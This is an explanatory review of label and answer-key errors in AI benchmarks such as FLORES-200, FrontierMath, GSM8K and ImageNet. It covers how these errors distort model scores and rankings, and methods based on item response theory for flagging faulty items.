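The best-documented cases of text labeled with the wrong language are in FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences for testing machine translation. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports that people checked the text was in the right language. Users later disputed this for Cantonese (Yue Chinese). People in Hong Kong speak Cantonese but usually write formal texts in Standard Written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin.

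*An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023) trained a program to recognise languages, using mostly colloquial written text as its Cantonese examples. On the FLORES-200 Cantonese sentences, the program had an F1 score of 0.006, where 1 means no missed sentences and no false alarms. It classified nearly all of them as Traditional Chinese, and four native speakers could not confidently tell the Cantonese set from the Traditional Chinese one.

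It is not settled whether the Cantonese label in FLORES-200 is wrong or just too broad. *GlotLID* (2023) repeats a user's report that the Cantonese data is completely wrong, but native speakers said that formal writing in Cantonese and Mandarin is very similar. Either way, a FLORES-200 score for Cantonese is poor evidence of how well a model handles colloquial written Cantonese. *GlotLID* also describes a file labelled Central Atlas Tamazight that a native speaker identified as Standard Moroccan Tamazight, a different Berber language. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) lists reports that the texts for four Arabic dialects are too similar to Standard Arabic.

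Speech data can also be labelled with the wrong language. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) used a program to classify the sentences that speakers read aloud, and found no Cantonese among those labelled as Hong Kong Cantonese in FLEURS, a speech benchmark. These cases show that some language labels are wrong, but they do not give an error rate for a whole benchmark.

### Labels used as filters

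Researchers testing a text-only model usually select the questions that need no image. If a geometry question about the area of a shaded region is wrongly marked as text-only, the model receives it without the diagram and can't work out the answer. Wrongly marking a question as needing an image drops a sound question from the text-only test and leaves one in the image test that a model can answer without looking. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test of questions with images, classifies 185 of its 2,548 questions, or 7.3%, as answerable from the text alone.

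A careful filter needs more than a search for words such as "diagram". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines an image as *decorative* if the text is enough to answer the question, *essential* if the image holds critical information that the text lacks, and *exclusive* if the question depends entirely on the image. A language model applies these definitions. If the model is unavailable, a simple program counts numbers and formulas as signs that the text is enough, and words such as "graph" as signs that the image matters. The program could easily misjudge a question that gives the values of five resistors but shows how they are connected only in a drawing.

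Filters often combine several labels, and Omni-MATH-2's tags for proofs, estimates and images allow this. The number of physics questions that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found in Humanity's Last Exam depended heavily on the labels used. The broad label "physics" gave 182, and adding narrower labels such as biophysics raised the number to 228. Keeping only text questions left 178, and requiring an exact answer left 144. The researchers then read these and removed 45 that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, which no label recorded. Of the remaining 99, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

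### Items that belong to two categories

Some items fit more than one category. One remedy is a written rule for choosing between them. *PhysElite* assigns a problem that combines mechanics and optics to the subject that poses the main reasoning challenge, and RVL-CDIP generally files a handwritten letter under "handwritten". Such rules make labels consistent, but the label still omits the other category.

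When an item fits two categories, multiple labels can record both. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) explains why multiple labels are needed when the model's task is to name the category. The same sentence can be natural in several Arabic dialects, but if the key lists only Egyptian, a model that answers "Levantine" is marked wrong even when that is also valid. An earlier dataset offered the label "general dialect" for such sentences, but some annotators hardly used it, and others chose it when they were unsure.

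Old single-label dialect data cannot simply be converted to multi-label data. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) points out that a sentence collected in one region may also be acceptable in another, so its label does not show which other dialects to rule out.

Multiple labels also make exact agreement less likely. *SHELF* (2026) cites a study of how different libraries catalogued 465,187 works. The cataloguers shared at least one subject heading at the concept level for 93.3% of the works, but assigned identical sets of headings to only 39.4%. A grader that required identical sets would reject much competent work, so graders should give credit for partial overlap.

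### Agreement between annotators

Builders can test their category definitions by having several people label the same items independently. Larson and Leach measured agreement on 1,500 RVL-CDIP pages and got a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74. This measure is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a test of writing formal software specifications, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 for three difficulty levels, based on only 50 items and two annotators who work closely together.

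Narrower categories are usually harder to agree on. For *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark about finding the right instructions for AI agents, three experts reviewed the categories that a language model had given to 200 items. All three agreed on 91.0% of the broad categories and 84.5% of the narrow ones. For *PersianMedQA* (2025), one specialist reviewed a sample of 200 questions and agreed with more than 90% of the subjects a model had assigned. Nobody else labelled the sample, so it is unclear how often a second specialist would have agreed.

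Some benchmark builders keep only the items on which all annotators agree. This removes doubtful labels but can also remove much of the benchmark. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), four language models sorted 94,317 questions into nine topics, and all four agreed on only 42,608 (45%).

Strict filtering can also remove a larger share of questions from some categories than from others. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* ran GPT-3.5 with five different prompts and took a majority vote to improve its specialty labels. Requiring all five votes to agree would keep 71% of the cardiology questions that had at least three votes, but only 32% of those in respiratory medicine.

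## How much errors change scores and rankings

Wrong answer keys usually lower a capable model's score, and leaked answers raise it. The net effect depends on how common each error is and how often the model gets credit for faulty questions. Rankings change only if the errors affect some models more than others.

### A formula for the reported score

Suppose that each item in a benchmark is sound, has a wrong key or leaks its answer, and that no item has both faults. A model's reported score is then

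S = (1 − w − l)a + wm + lh

- *w* is the share of items with a wrong key.
- *l* is the share of items that leak their answer.
- *a* is the model's accuracy on sound items.
- *m* is how often the model's answer matches a wrong key.
- *h* is the model's accuracy on leaked items.

Each term in the formula is the share of one type of item multiplied by how often the model earns the mark on that type. An item that is missing its figure can be grouped with the items that have wrong keys, because the model earns the mark only if it happens to give the recorded answer.

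If an auditor removed every faulty item, the score would be *a*. The change from the reported score is

a − S = w(a − m) − l(h − a)

The wrong keys cost the model *w*(*a* − *m*), and the leaks gave it *l*(*h* − *a*).

By the same formula, leaked answers raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. Suppose 3% of the items state their answers, every model gets those items right, and no answer keys are wrong. A model with a real accuracy of 50% gains 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 points, while a model at 95% gains 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 points. This narrows the gap slightly, but the weaker model cannot overtake the stronger one because both get full marks on the leaked items. The gains are smaller where leaks are rare, as in KMMLU.

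### How a weaker model can come out ahead

Wrong keys can reverse the order of two models. In this example, 6% of the keys are wrong and nothing leaks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on sound items | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong keys matched | 2% | 40% |
| Points from sound items | 0.94 × 95 = 89.3 | 0.94 × 93 = 87.4 |
| Points from wrong keys | 0.06 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 |
| **Reported score** | **89.4%** | **89.8%** |

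Model A is better at the task, but model B has the higher score. Removing the faulty items would add 5.6 points to A's score and 3.2 to B's, which would put A ahead.

A model that picks at random among four options matches a wrong key about 25% of the time, so random guessing doesn't explain B's 40% match rate. B's training data may have included the answer file, or B may make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key. In practice, the rate can be much higher, as with LayoutLMv3 on the relabelled pages of RVL-CDIP.

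In general, B overtakes A when

w(m<sub>B</sub> − m<sub>A</sub>) > (1 − w)(a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>)

If A's real lead over B is 2 points and 6% of the answer keys are wrong, B outscores A only if it matches the wrong keys at a rate more than 31 points higher than A's. With 1% wrong keys, the required difference is 198 points, which is impossible. Even if B matched every wrong key and A matched none, 6% wrong keys could hide a real lead of at most 6.4 points, so reversals happen between models that are already close.

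If A and B matched wrong keys equally often, A would still lead, by 1.88 points instead of 2. Errors that affect all models equally make the scores wrong but don't change the ranking. The ranking can change when an error favours one model, for example when a grader rejects the way another model writes its answers.

Chance can also reverse a close ranking. On a test of 1,000 items, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. Adding items reduces this margin, but it doesn't reduce the effect of wrong answer keys if the new items have the same fault rate. A very large test would then put B ahead of A with high statistical confidence.

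### False ceilings

Wrong keys also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, so it wrongly appears to have room for improvement.

The same 6% matters little for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one. The table assumes that the model never matches a wrong key:

| Accuracy on sound items | Reported score | Points lost | Share of lost points that fall on wrong keys |
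|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 47.0% | 53.0 | 11% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 24.8 | 24% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 10.7 | 56% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 6.9 | 86% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 6.0 | 100% |

When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, most of its apparent mistakes are faults in the benchmark, and real progress is hard to see. If a developer halves the model's real error rate from 2% to 1%, the points lost fall only from 7.9 to 6.9.

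A score above the ceiling is more worrying than a score below it. To score 97% on this benchmark, a model would have to match the wrong answer key on at least half of the mislabelled questions, which suggests that it has memorised the answers or learned the same mistakes.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one.

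In October 2025, the best score on a single run of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled all the runs the group had collected and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI estimated by extrapolation that this figure would stay below 70% even if the runs were repeated indefinitely. It had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Allowing for 10% being faulty, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the day.

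The share of faulty problems turned out to be much higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group released version 2 on June 12, with these changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026):

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
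| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| **All problems** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **338** |

The corrections and removals cover 42% of the original problems, six times the first estimate. In Tiers 1–3, 172 of the 300 problems, or 57%, needed no change. Models had solved the same share by October 2025. The match is partly chance, since some sound problems were surely too hard and a model could sometimes produce the recorded answer to a faulty one. But faulty problems probably caused much of the apparent limit on the models' scores.

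Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath version 1. On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% and 88%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These are different models, so the gap combines real improvement with the effect of the corrections. Epoch AI says the corrections raised scores across the board and left rankings similar.

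The formula explains how 42% of the problems could be faulty without changing the models' ranking much. Because the answers are so hard to guess, *m* is close to zero for every model. Each score is then roughly (1 − *w*)*a*, and multiplying every model's accuracy by the same number doesn't change their order.

Measuring the effect of the corrections requires scores for the same model on both versions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4 and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The corrections cannot explain the whole rise. A score of 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private problems in version 1, and version 2 has 41 private problems. The corrections would raise the score most if GPT-5.5 had failed every problem that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, and then solved all 12 of the corrected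 ones. Even then, it would have only 29 of 41, or 70.7%. Luck or different test settings must explain the rest, and perhaps much more.

An earlier repair shows more clearly that fixing errors can raise some models' scores and not others'. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that the group fixed in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and when Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gained credit for it. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. Each problem was worth about 2.1 points, so those two models each gained roughly 4 points, while models from other companies gained nothing.

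These errors had lowered the scores of models that could solve the problems, while a model that would have failed anyway loses no points when the answer key is wrong. On a very hard test, a few faulty problems can hide the strongest model's lead.

All the models that gained came from OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI withholds some of them to check whether this access helps. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the rest. Access went with a higher score in one comparison and a lower score in the other, so there is no clear sign that it raised the model's scores.

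The same change log mentions a public sample problem with a misprinted statement. Several models had correctly solved the problem as printed, getting 281718171540, but the answer key was for the problem its author had meant to write.

Corrections can also lower scores, as they did on SWE-bench when auditors discounted passes that depended on leaked solutions or weak tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that part of agents' apparent yearly progress comes from changes in measurement. A chart that joins scores from two versions of FrontierMath would also mix changes in measurement with changes in ability.

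### DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K

Revising GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, changed rankings much more. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, moved from third-lowest to second-highest after the revision. Human reviewers had found that 88 of the 997 questions analyzed (8.8%) were invalid, a far smaller share than in FrontierMath.

Grader faults probably explain much of the jump. The researchers also checked the first 100 GSM8K questions against responses from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same benchmarks. About 30 were invalid. By the reported percentages, 28 of these had grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. In a typical grading problem, the answer is 4 and the grader rejects "$4.00". A model that writes prices with two decimal places therefore scores lower than an equally good model that writes whole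 numbers.

GSM8K is also an easy test for current models, so their scores lie close together. If ten models score between 93% and 96%, a model that gains three points when errors are corrected can move from last place to first. DeepSeek-R1's move from near the bottom to second place therefore means that the old ranking was unreliable, but it does not mean that the model's original score was low.

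### Mislabelled images and the ranking of classifiers

Before the current generation of language models, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied the same question in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. In the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images.

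They then compared 34 image classifiers. Correcting the labels, or removing images that had no clear label, left the overall ranking largely unchanged.

The order was very different on the mislabelled images alone. These were 1,428 images for which most of the five crowd workers agreed on the same new label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 on these images under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. NASNet had a high *m* in the formula, and Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks had learned the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

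Some of this reversal results from the comparison itself, because a classifier's answer cannot match both the old label and the new one. A network that often matches the old label therefore has fewer chances to match the new one. The method may also have favoured the ResNet family, because the researchers used a ResNet-50 to find suspect images and suggest the new labels. ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels, just behind ResNet-18.

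The 1,428 images make up only 2.9% of those with a usable label, too few to affect the overall result. To imitate noisier datasets, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of relabelled ones. When that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy. Someone choosing between the two on such a dataset using only the original labels would pick the wrong network.

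### Corrected labels in tests of factual consistency

Errors in a dataset's original labels can also make language models look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) examines four datasets in which each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the source supports the second text. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original label wrongly marks the second text, "She is the nominee in 2016", as unsupported.

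The researchers took 160 items from each dataset and combined four language models' answers to each item into one. Where the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the reviewers judged wrong | Disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
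| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Wrong labels caused most of the models' apparent mistakes on BEGIN. Nahum and colleagues report that language models score up to 15% higher when the labels are correct.

The method favours the models, though. The reviewers examined only the items on which the combined answer and the label disagreed, so their corrections could raise the combined answer's score but never lower it. If the models and the original annotators had made the same mistake, the wrong answer still counted as correct. The corrections are good evidence that the labels were poor, but they probably overstate the gain in the models' scores somewhat.

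### Do rankings usually survive?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has argued that rankings are much more robust than scores. In his 2024 conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks*, he listed annotator errors among the topics on which research challenges conventional wisdom. However, he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

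According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on Hardt's book, model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

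When annotators are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect only one label per item, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which summarises work by Hardt's group. A majority vote among three annotators gives cleaner labels, but a fixed budget then covers only a third as many items.

A test with yes-or-no answers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose annotators make mistakes at random. On an item with a wrong key, a model that knows the answer loses the mark and a model that gets it wrong gains it, so *m* = 1 − *a* and the score is

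S = (1 − w)a + w(1 − a) = w + (1 − 2w)a

If a fraction *w* of the answer keys is wrong, a better model still has a higher expected score as long as *w* is less than half. The errors multiply the expected gap between models by 1 − 2*w*.

Suppose a benchmark builder can afford 3,000 labels and each annotator is wrong 10% of the time. With one label per item, the test has 3,000 items, and a real lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.6. With three labels per item and a majority vote, 2.8% of the final labels are wrong and the lead shrinks only to 1.89, but the test has just 1,000 items, so its margin of error is about 1.7 times as large. The larger test is therefore more likely to rank the better model first, even though more of its labels are wrong.

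This argument depends on the errors being random. FrontierMath's errors were not random, but they resembled random errors in that hardly any model could match a wrong answer key. The ranking of models held there and in an audit of a medical benchmark. The errors in GSM8K and RVL-CDIP were systematic. In GSM8K, a grader that rejects one way of writing prices repeatedly penalises the same models, and networks trained on RVL-CDIP had learned its wrong labels. Adding more items does not cancel systematic errors.

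The ImageNot result is also a limited guide to language models, because ImageNot trained every network on the same data before testing it. Companies train language models on different data, some of which may include a benchmark's answers, so the models can differ much more in how often they match wrong answers in the answer key.

Errors can change which model ranks first even when they barely affect the ranking as a whole. If a correction swaps the top two of 30 models and leaves the other 28 in place, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings is still close to 1, but a buyer who wants the top-ranked model would now choose a different one. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and that developers rely on scores when they decide on funding and research.

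### When developers train towards the test

Even when the ranking of finished models is stable, a benchmark may not be safe to use during development. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* after reviewing samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each example as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

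Unchecked machine translations had the smallest share of valid examples. The annotators found no valid examples in the sample from HellaSwag-IS, a translated test of everyday reasoning. Less than 10% of the translated MMLU sample was valid, but it contained only 28 questions and the annotators often disagreed. They found no severely flawed examples in WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted.

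Ingimundarson and colleagues consider the argument that a flawed benchmark may still show which model is better if 80% of its items are valid and the sample is large. They reply that flawed benchmarks can do harm once developers use them to optimise models, whether or not short-term comparisons are reliable.

Suppose 20% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong and a developer compares two ways of training a model. The first raises accuracy on correctly labelled items by 5 points, which adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the score. The second leaves accuracy on those items unchanged but makes the model match wrong answers in the key 30 points more often, which adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. A developer who trusts the score will choose the second method, which teaches the model nothing useful. Repeating this choice over many versions could make the model steadily more likely to reproduce the benchmark's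 mistakes.

A mistranslated item in the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, might teach a model the wrong name for a country. The options are all countries or other political entities, and the correct one is Turkey, but the Icelandic text has *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*. A model that treats *kalkúnn* as the country's name is marked correct. Ingimundarson and colleagues expect such errors to matter more in small languages, where there is less good text to outweigh them.

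The Icelandic study did not measure any effect on rankings or on later models, so this remains a hypothesis. Northcutt and colleagues suggested a similar process for ImageNet, where designers had for years chosen between networks by their scores on the original labels. They could not rule out other explanations, such as large networks fitting the errors in their training data more closely.

Hardt's argument and the Icelandic objection can both be right, because Hardt's evidence is about how existing models rank, while Ingimundarson and colleagues are worried about the models developers build next.

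### When a cleaner test gives a higher score

Scores can rise after cleaning even when the errors had not been hiding the models' ability. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2026) audited three tests of social reasoning: SocialIQa, FauxPas-EAI and ToMi. Such tests measure, for example, whether a model can tell what a character in a story believes or whether someone has said something tactless. The researchers used five language models, from GPT-3 to o1, to help find problems, and then had people annotate the items. They found duplicates, ambiguous wording and implausible answers.

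The models often scored higher on the cleaned subsets. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to erratic effects of surface wording rather than to better reasoning. Results varied considerably with small changes in phrasing and with whether the model received the context. A model that understood the stories should have been less affected by such changes.

Cleaning a benchmark can raise a model's score in at least three ways. It can give credit for correct answers that were marked wrong, as when a corrected grader accepts "$4.00". This is the only one of the three that means the old score understated what the model could do. Cleaning can also remove hard items along with faulty ones, especially if the auditors began with the items that models failed, or it can leave items whose wording happens to suit the models.

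Auditors can test for two other explanations of a score change after a benchmark is corrected. Removing the same number of error-free items of similar difficulty would show how much of a rise in scores comes from losing hard items. Rewording error-free items without changing their meaning would show how much scores change from rewording alone. If rewording changes scores as much as repairing faulty items does, the change after repair is weak evidence about the model's ability.

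## Finding suspect questions from model responses

Reading every question in a large benchmark takes a lot of expert time, so auditors try to start with the questions most likely to be faulty. Existing model responses can point to many of them. The main clue is that strong models fail a question that weak models pass, because strong models should usually do better when the answer key is right.

### Six models and four questions

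The table gives invented results for six models, from the strongest to the weakest. A tick means that the model's answer matched the key.

| Model | Score on whole test | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| A | 94% | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| B | 90% | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| C | 83% | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| D | 71% | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| E | 60% | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| F | 48% | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

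Question 1 looks easy and question 2 looks hard, but the results on both are consistent with the models' overall ranking. The results on question 3 are not, because the two models that matched its key average about 60% on the whole test, while the four that missed it average about 82%. A wrong key would explain this, because it marks correct answers as wrong, and stronger models are more likely to give them.

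The options the models chose are a second clue. If A, B and C all picked the same option, it may be the right answer. If they picked three different ones, the question may be missing information needed to answer it. This is the only clue for question 4, because no model matched its key.

Six models are too few for a firm conclusion. Suppose question 3 has a correct answer key but is so hard that every model guesses at random among four options. The chance that the three strongest models all get it wrong and at least one of the other three gets it right is 0.75³ × (1 − 0.75³), or about 24%.

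### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a method finds errors:

precision = (flagged items that really have errors) ÷ (all flagged items)

recall = (flagged items that really have errors) ÷ (all items that have errors)

If a test has 50 faulty items and a method flags 40 items, 30 of them faulty, the method's precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Precision is easier to measure because auditors only have to check the flagged items. To measure recall, they also need to know how many faulty items the method missed.

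Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, links the two numbers with a formula:

precision = (share of all items with errors) × recall ÷ (share of items flagged)

In the example, precision is 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75. Precision therefore depends on the share of benchmark items that are faulty as well as on the method. A method that flags 60% of faulty items and 1% of sound ones has a precision of 76% if one item in 20 is faulty, but only 23% if one in 200 is.

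Guo tested this kind of flagging on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. People have relabelled these photographs twice, and by the relabelling that Guo mainly uses, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. A single classifier, ResNet-50, disagreed with the label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. When Guo used 66 classifiers, all of them disagreed with the label on 1,892 images, and 61% of those labels were wrong. Requiring more agreement made each flag more reliable but missed more errors, since by the formula the first rule has a recall of about 63% and the second only about 21%.

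People who build hard tests by keeping only the items that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, also risk keeping items with wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard kept images that one model misclassified in all 324 crops tried. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also kept images that a model misclassified, but Guo's audit put its rate of wrong labels at 10%, about the same as in ImageNet itself. People had been asked to pick out clear images of a single object for ImageNet-A, which may have kept the rate down.

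### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, describes each question with a curve. The curve gives the chance that a test taker of a certain ability answers correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(θ − b)))

- *θ* is the ability of the test taker, here a language model.
- *b* is the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
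- *d* is the discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

A program searches for the values of *θ*, *b* and *d* that make the whole table of right and wrong marks most probable. It needs no prior information about which models are strong. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

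Take a yes-or-no question with *b* = 0 and *d* = 1.5. A weak model with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance of answering correctly, an average model 50%, and a strong model with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance. If the key is wrong, a model matches it only by giving the wrong answer, so the chance of a match is

1 − P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(θ − b)))

This is the original formula with the sign of *d* reversed. The question now seems to have a discrimination of −1.5, and the weak model has the 82% chance of being marked correct.

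When a question with four options has a wrong key, only some of the models' mistakes match it. If wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, the weak, average and strong models match the key 27%, 17% and 6% of the time. The match rate still falls as ability rises, so the program will tend to give the question a negative *d*, of about −0.9.

The sign of *d* is evidence about whether the key is correct, but it isn't proof. If almost no model picks the keyed option, the curve is flat and close to zero, and the program may treat the question as extremely hard. A question with a correct key can also have a negative *d* if strong models choose a misleading wrong option while weak models guess.

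### Land and Bikel's indicator

Land and Bikel adapted IRT to search for wrong keys in seven benchmarks. Their version adds a floor *c*, which allows for lucky guesses, and a ceiling *u*, the chance that even an extremely strong model matches the key:

P(match) = c + (u − c) / (1 + exp(−d(θ − b)))

They keep *d* positive, so the curve rises when the ceiling is above the floor and falls when it is below. The method has five steps:

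1. Run many models on every item. Land and Bikel used 114 models from 2023 to 2026, and left out near-duplicates whose patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more.
2. Set aside items that cannot separate the models. These were 137 items whose most common answer was invalid or tied and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. That left 19,164 items.
3. Estimate each model's ability from the items that better models tended to get right. Here 16,300 items qualified. Excluding the rest at this stage keeps most wrong keys from distorting the abilities.
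4. Hold the abilities fixed and fit two curves to each item, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0. The first can only rise with ability and the second can only fall.
5. Subtract the fit of the rising curve from the fit of the falling one. A positive result means that the falling curve explains the responses better, and the items with the highest results go to the top of the list for review.

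The measure of fit is the average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the curve gives each mark, averaged over the marks. On question 3 in the invented table, two of the six models matched the key, so the best-fitting rising curve is flat at one third, with an average log-likelihood of −0.64. A falling curve that gives the three weakest models a two-thirds chance of matching the key and the three strongest almost none has an average of −0.32. The indicator is therefore at least 0.32, and question 3 goes on the list.

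Land and Bikel compared this ranking with several others. They counted only wrong keys and left out subjective ones.

| How the items are ranked | Precision in top 100 | Precision in top 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Share of the ten strongest models that miss the key | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four IRT values | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Lowest fitted ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% |
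| Share of all models that miss the key | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| Lowest *d* in the basic IRT model | 95.0% | 72.5% |

The method in the second row also performs strongly and needs no curve fitting. Counting the failures of all 114 models works much worse, because it ranks hard questions high along with faulty ones.

Precision is lower for items further down the list. The indicator was positive for 874 items, and 81% of these had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the other items. Because the other items are far more numerous, these figures imply a recall of only a little over half.

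All these percentages are based on labels from GPT-5.4, because people could not check 20,000 items. GPT-5.4 compared other models' arguments for the recorded answer and for its main rival, then chose between them. Land and Bikel themselves read every item with an indicator above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a recorded answer they considered subjective. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it barely changed the ranking, but it could still share mistakes with the other models.

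The method needs a large group of models. Its precision in the top 100 questions was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven, counting how many models gave an answer that didn't match the key did slightly better, at 75%.

GPQA Diamond can be used to check for false alarms because two experts confirmed each of its answer keys. The indicator flagged six of its 165 items. One is about which genomics mistakes most often cause hard-to-spot errors. The key lists two mistakes, and the main rival answer adds a third. Land and Bikel treat all six keys as correct and suggest that weak models guessed while strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer. They acknowledge that responses alone are not enough to tell this apart from a wrong key.

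### A model that agreed with the errors

Once auditors have a list of probable errors, they can also look for models that match the wrong keys unusually often. The models Land and Bikel tested included six reward models, which score other models' responses and help to train them. On tests of which response is better, one of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

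A model that judged only the quality of the responses should not agree so often with wrong keys. Its training data may be contaminated with benchmark items, since the developers used 40 million pairs of responses from public collections. They may also have tuned the model too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data, and a model may share a benchmark's way of labelling for some other reason. High agreement with wrong keys is therefore a good reason to look for contamination, but it doesn't prove it.

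### The statistics in *Fantastic Bugs*

Simpler statistics can also find reversed questions. Most leaderboards rely on the assumption that a model's total score contains all the information about its ability. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under this assumption, the responses must follow an IRT model in which every question has the same positive discrimination. The chance of passing any question then rises with the same ability, so models that pass one question should be more likely to pass another, and a question that breaks this pattern is suspect.

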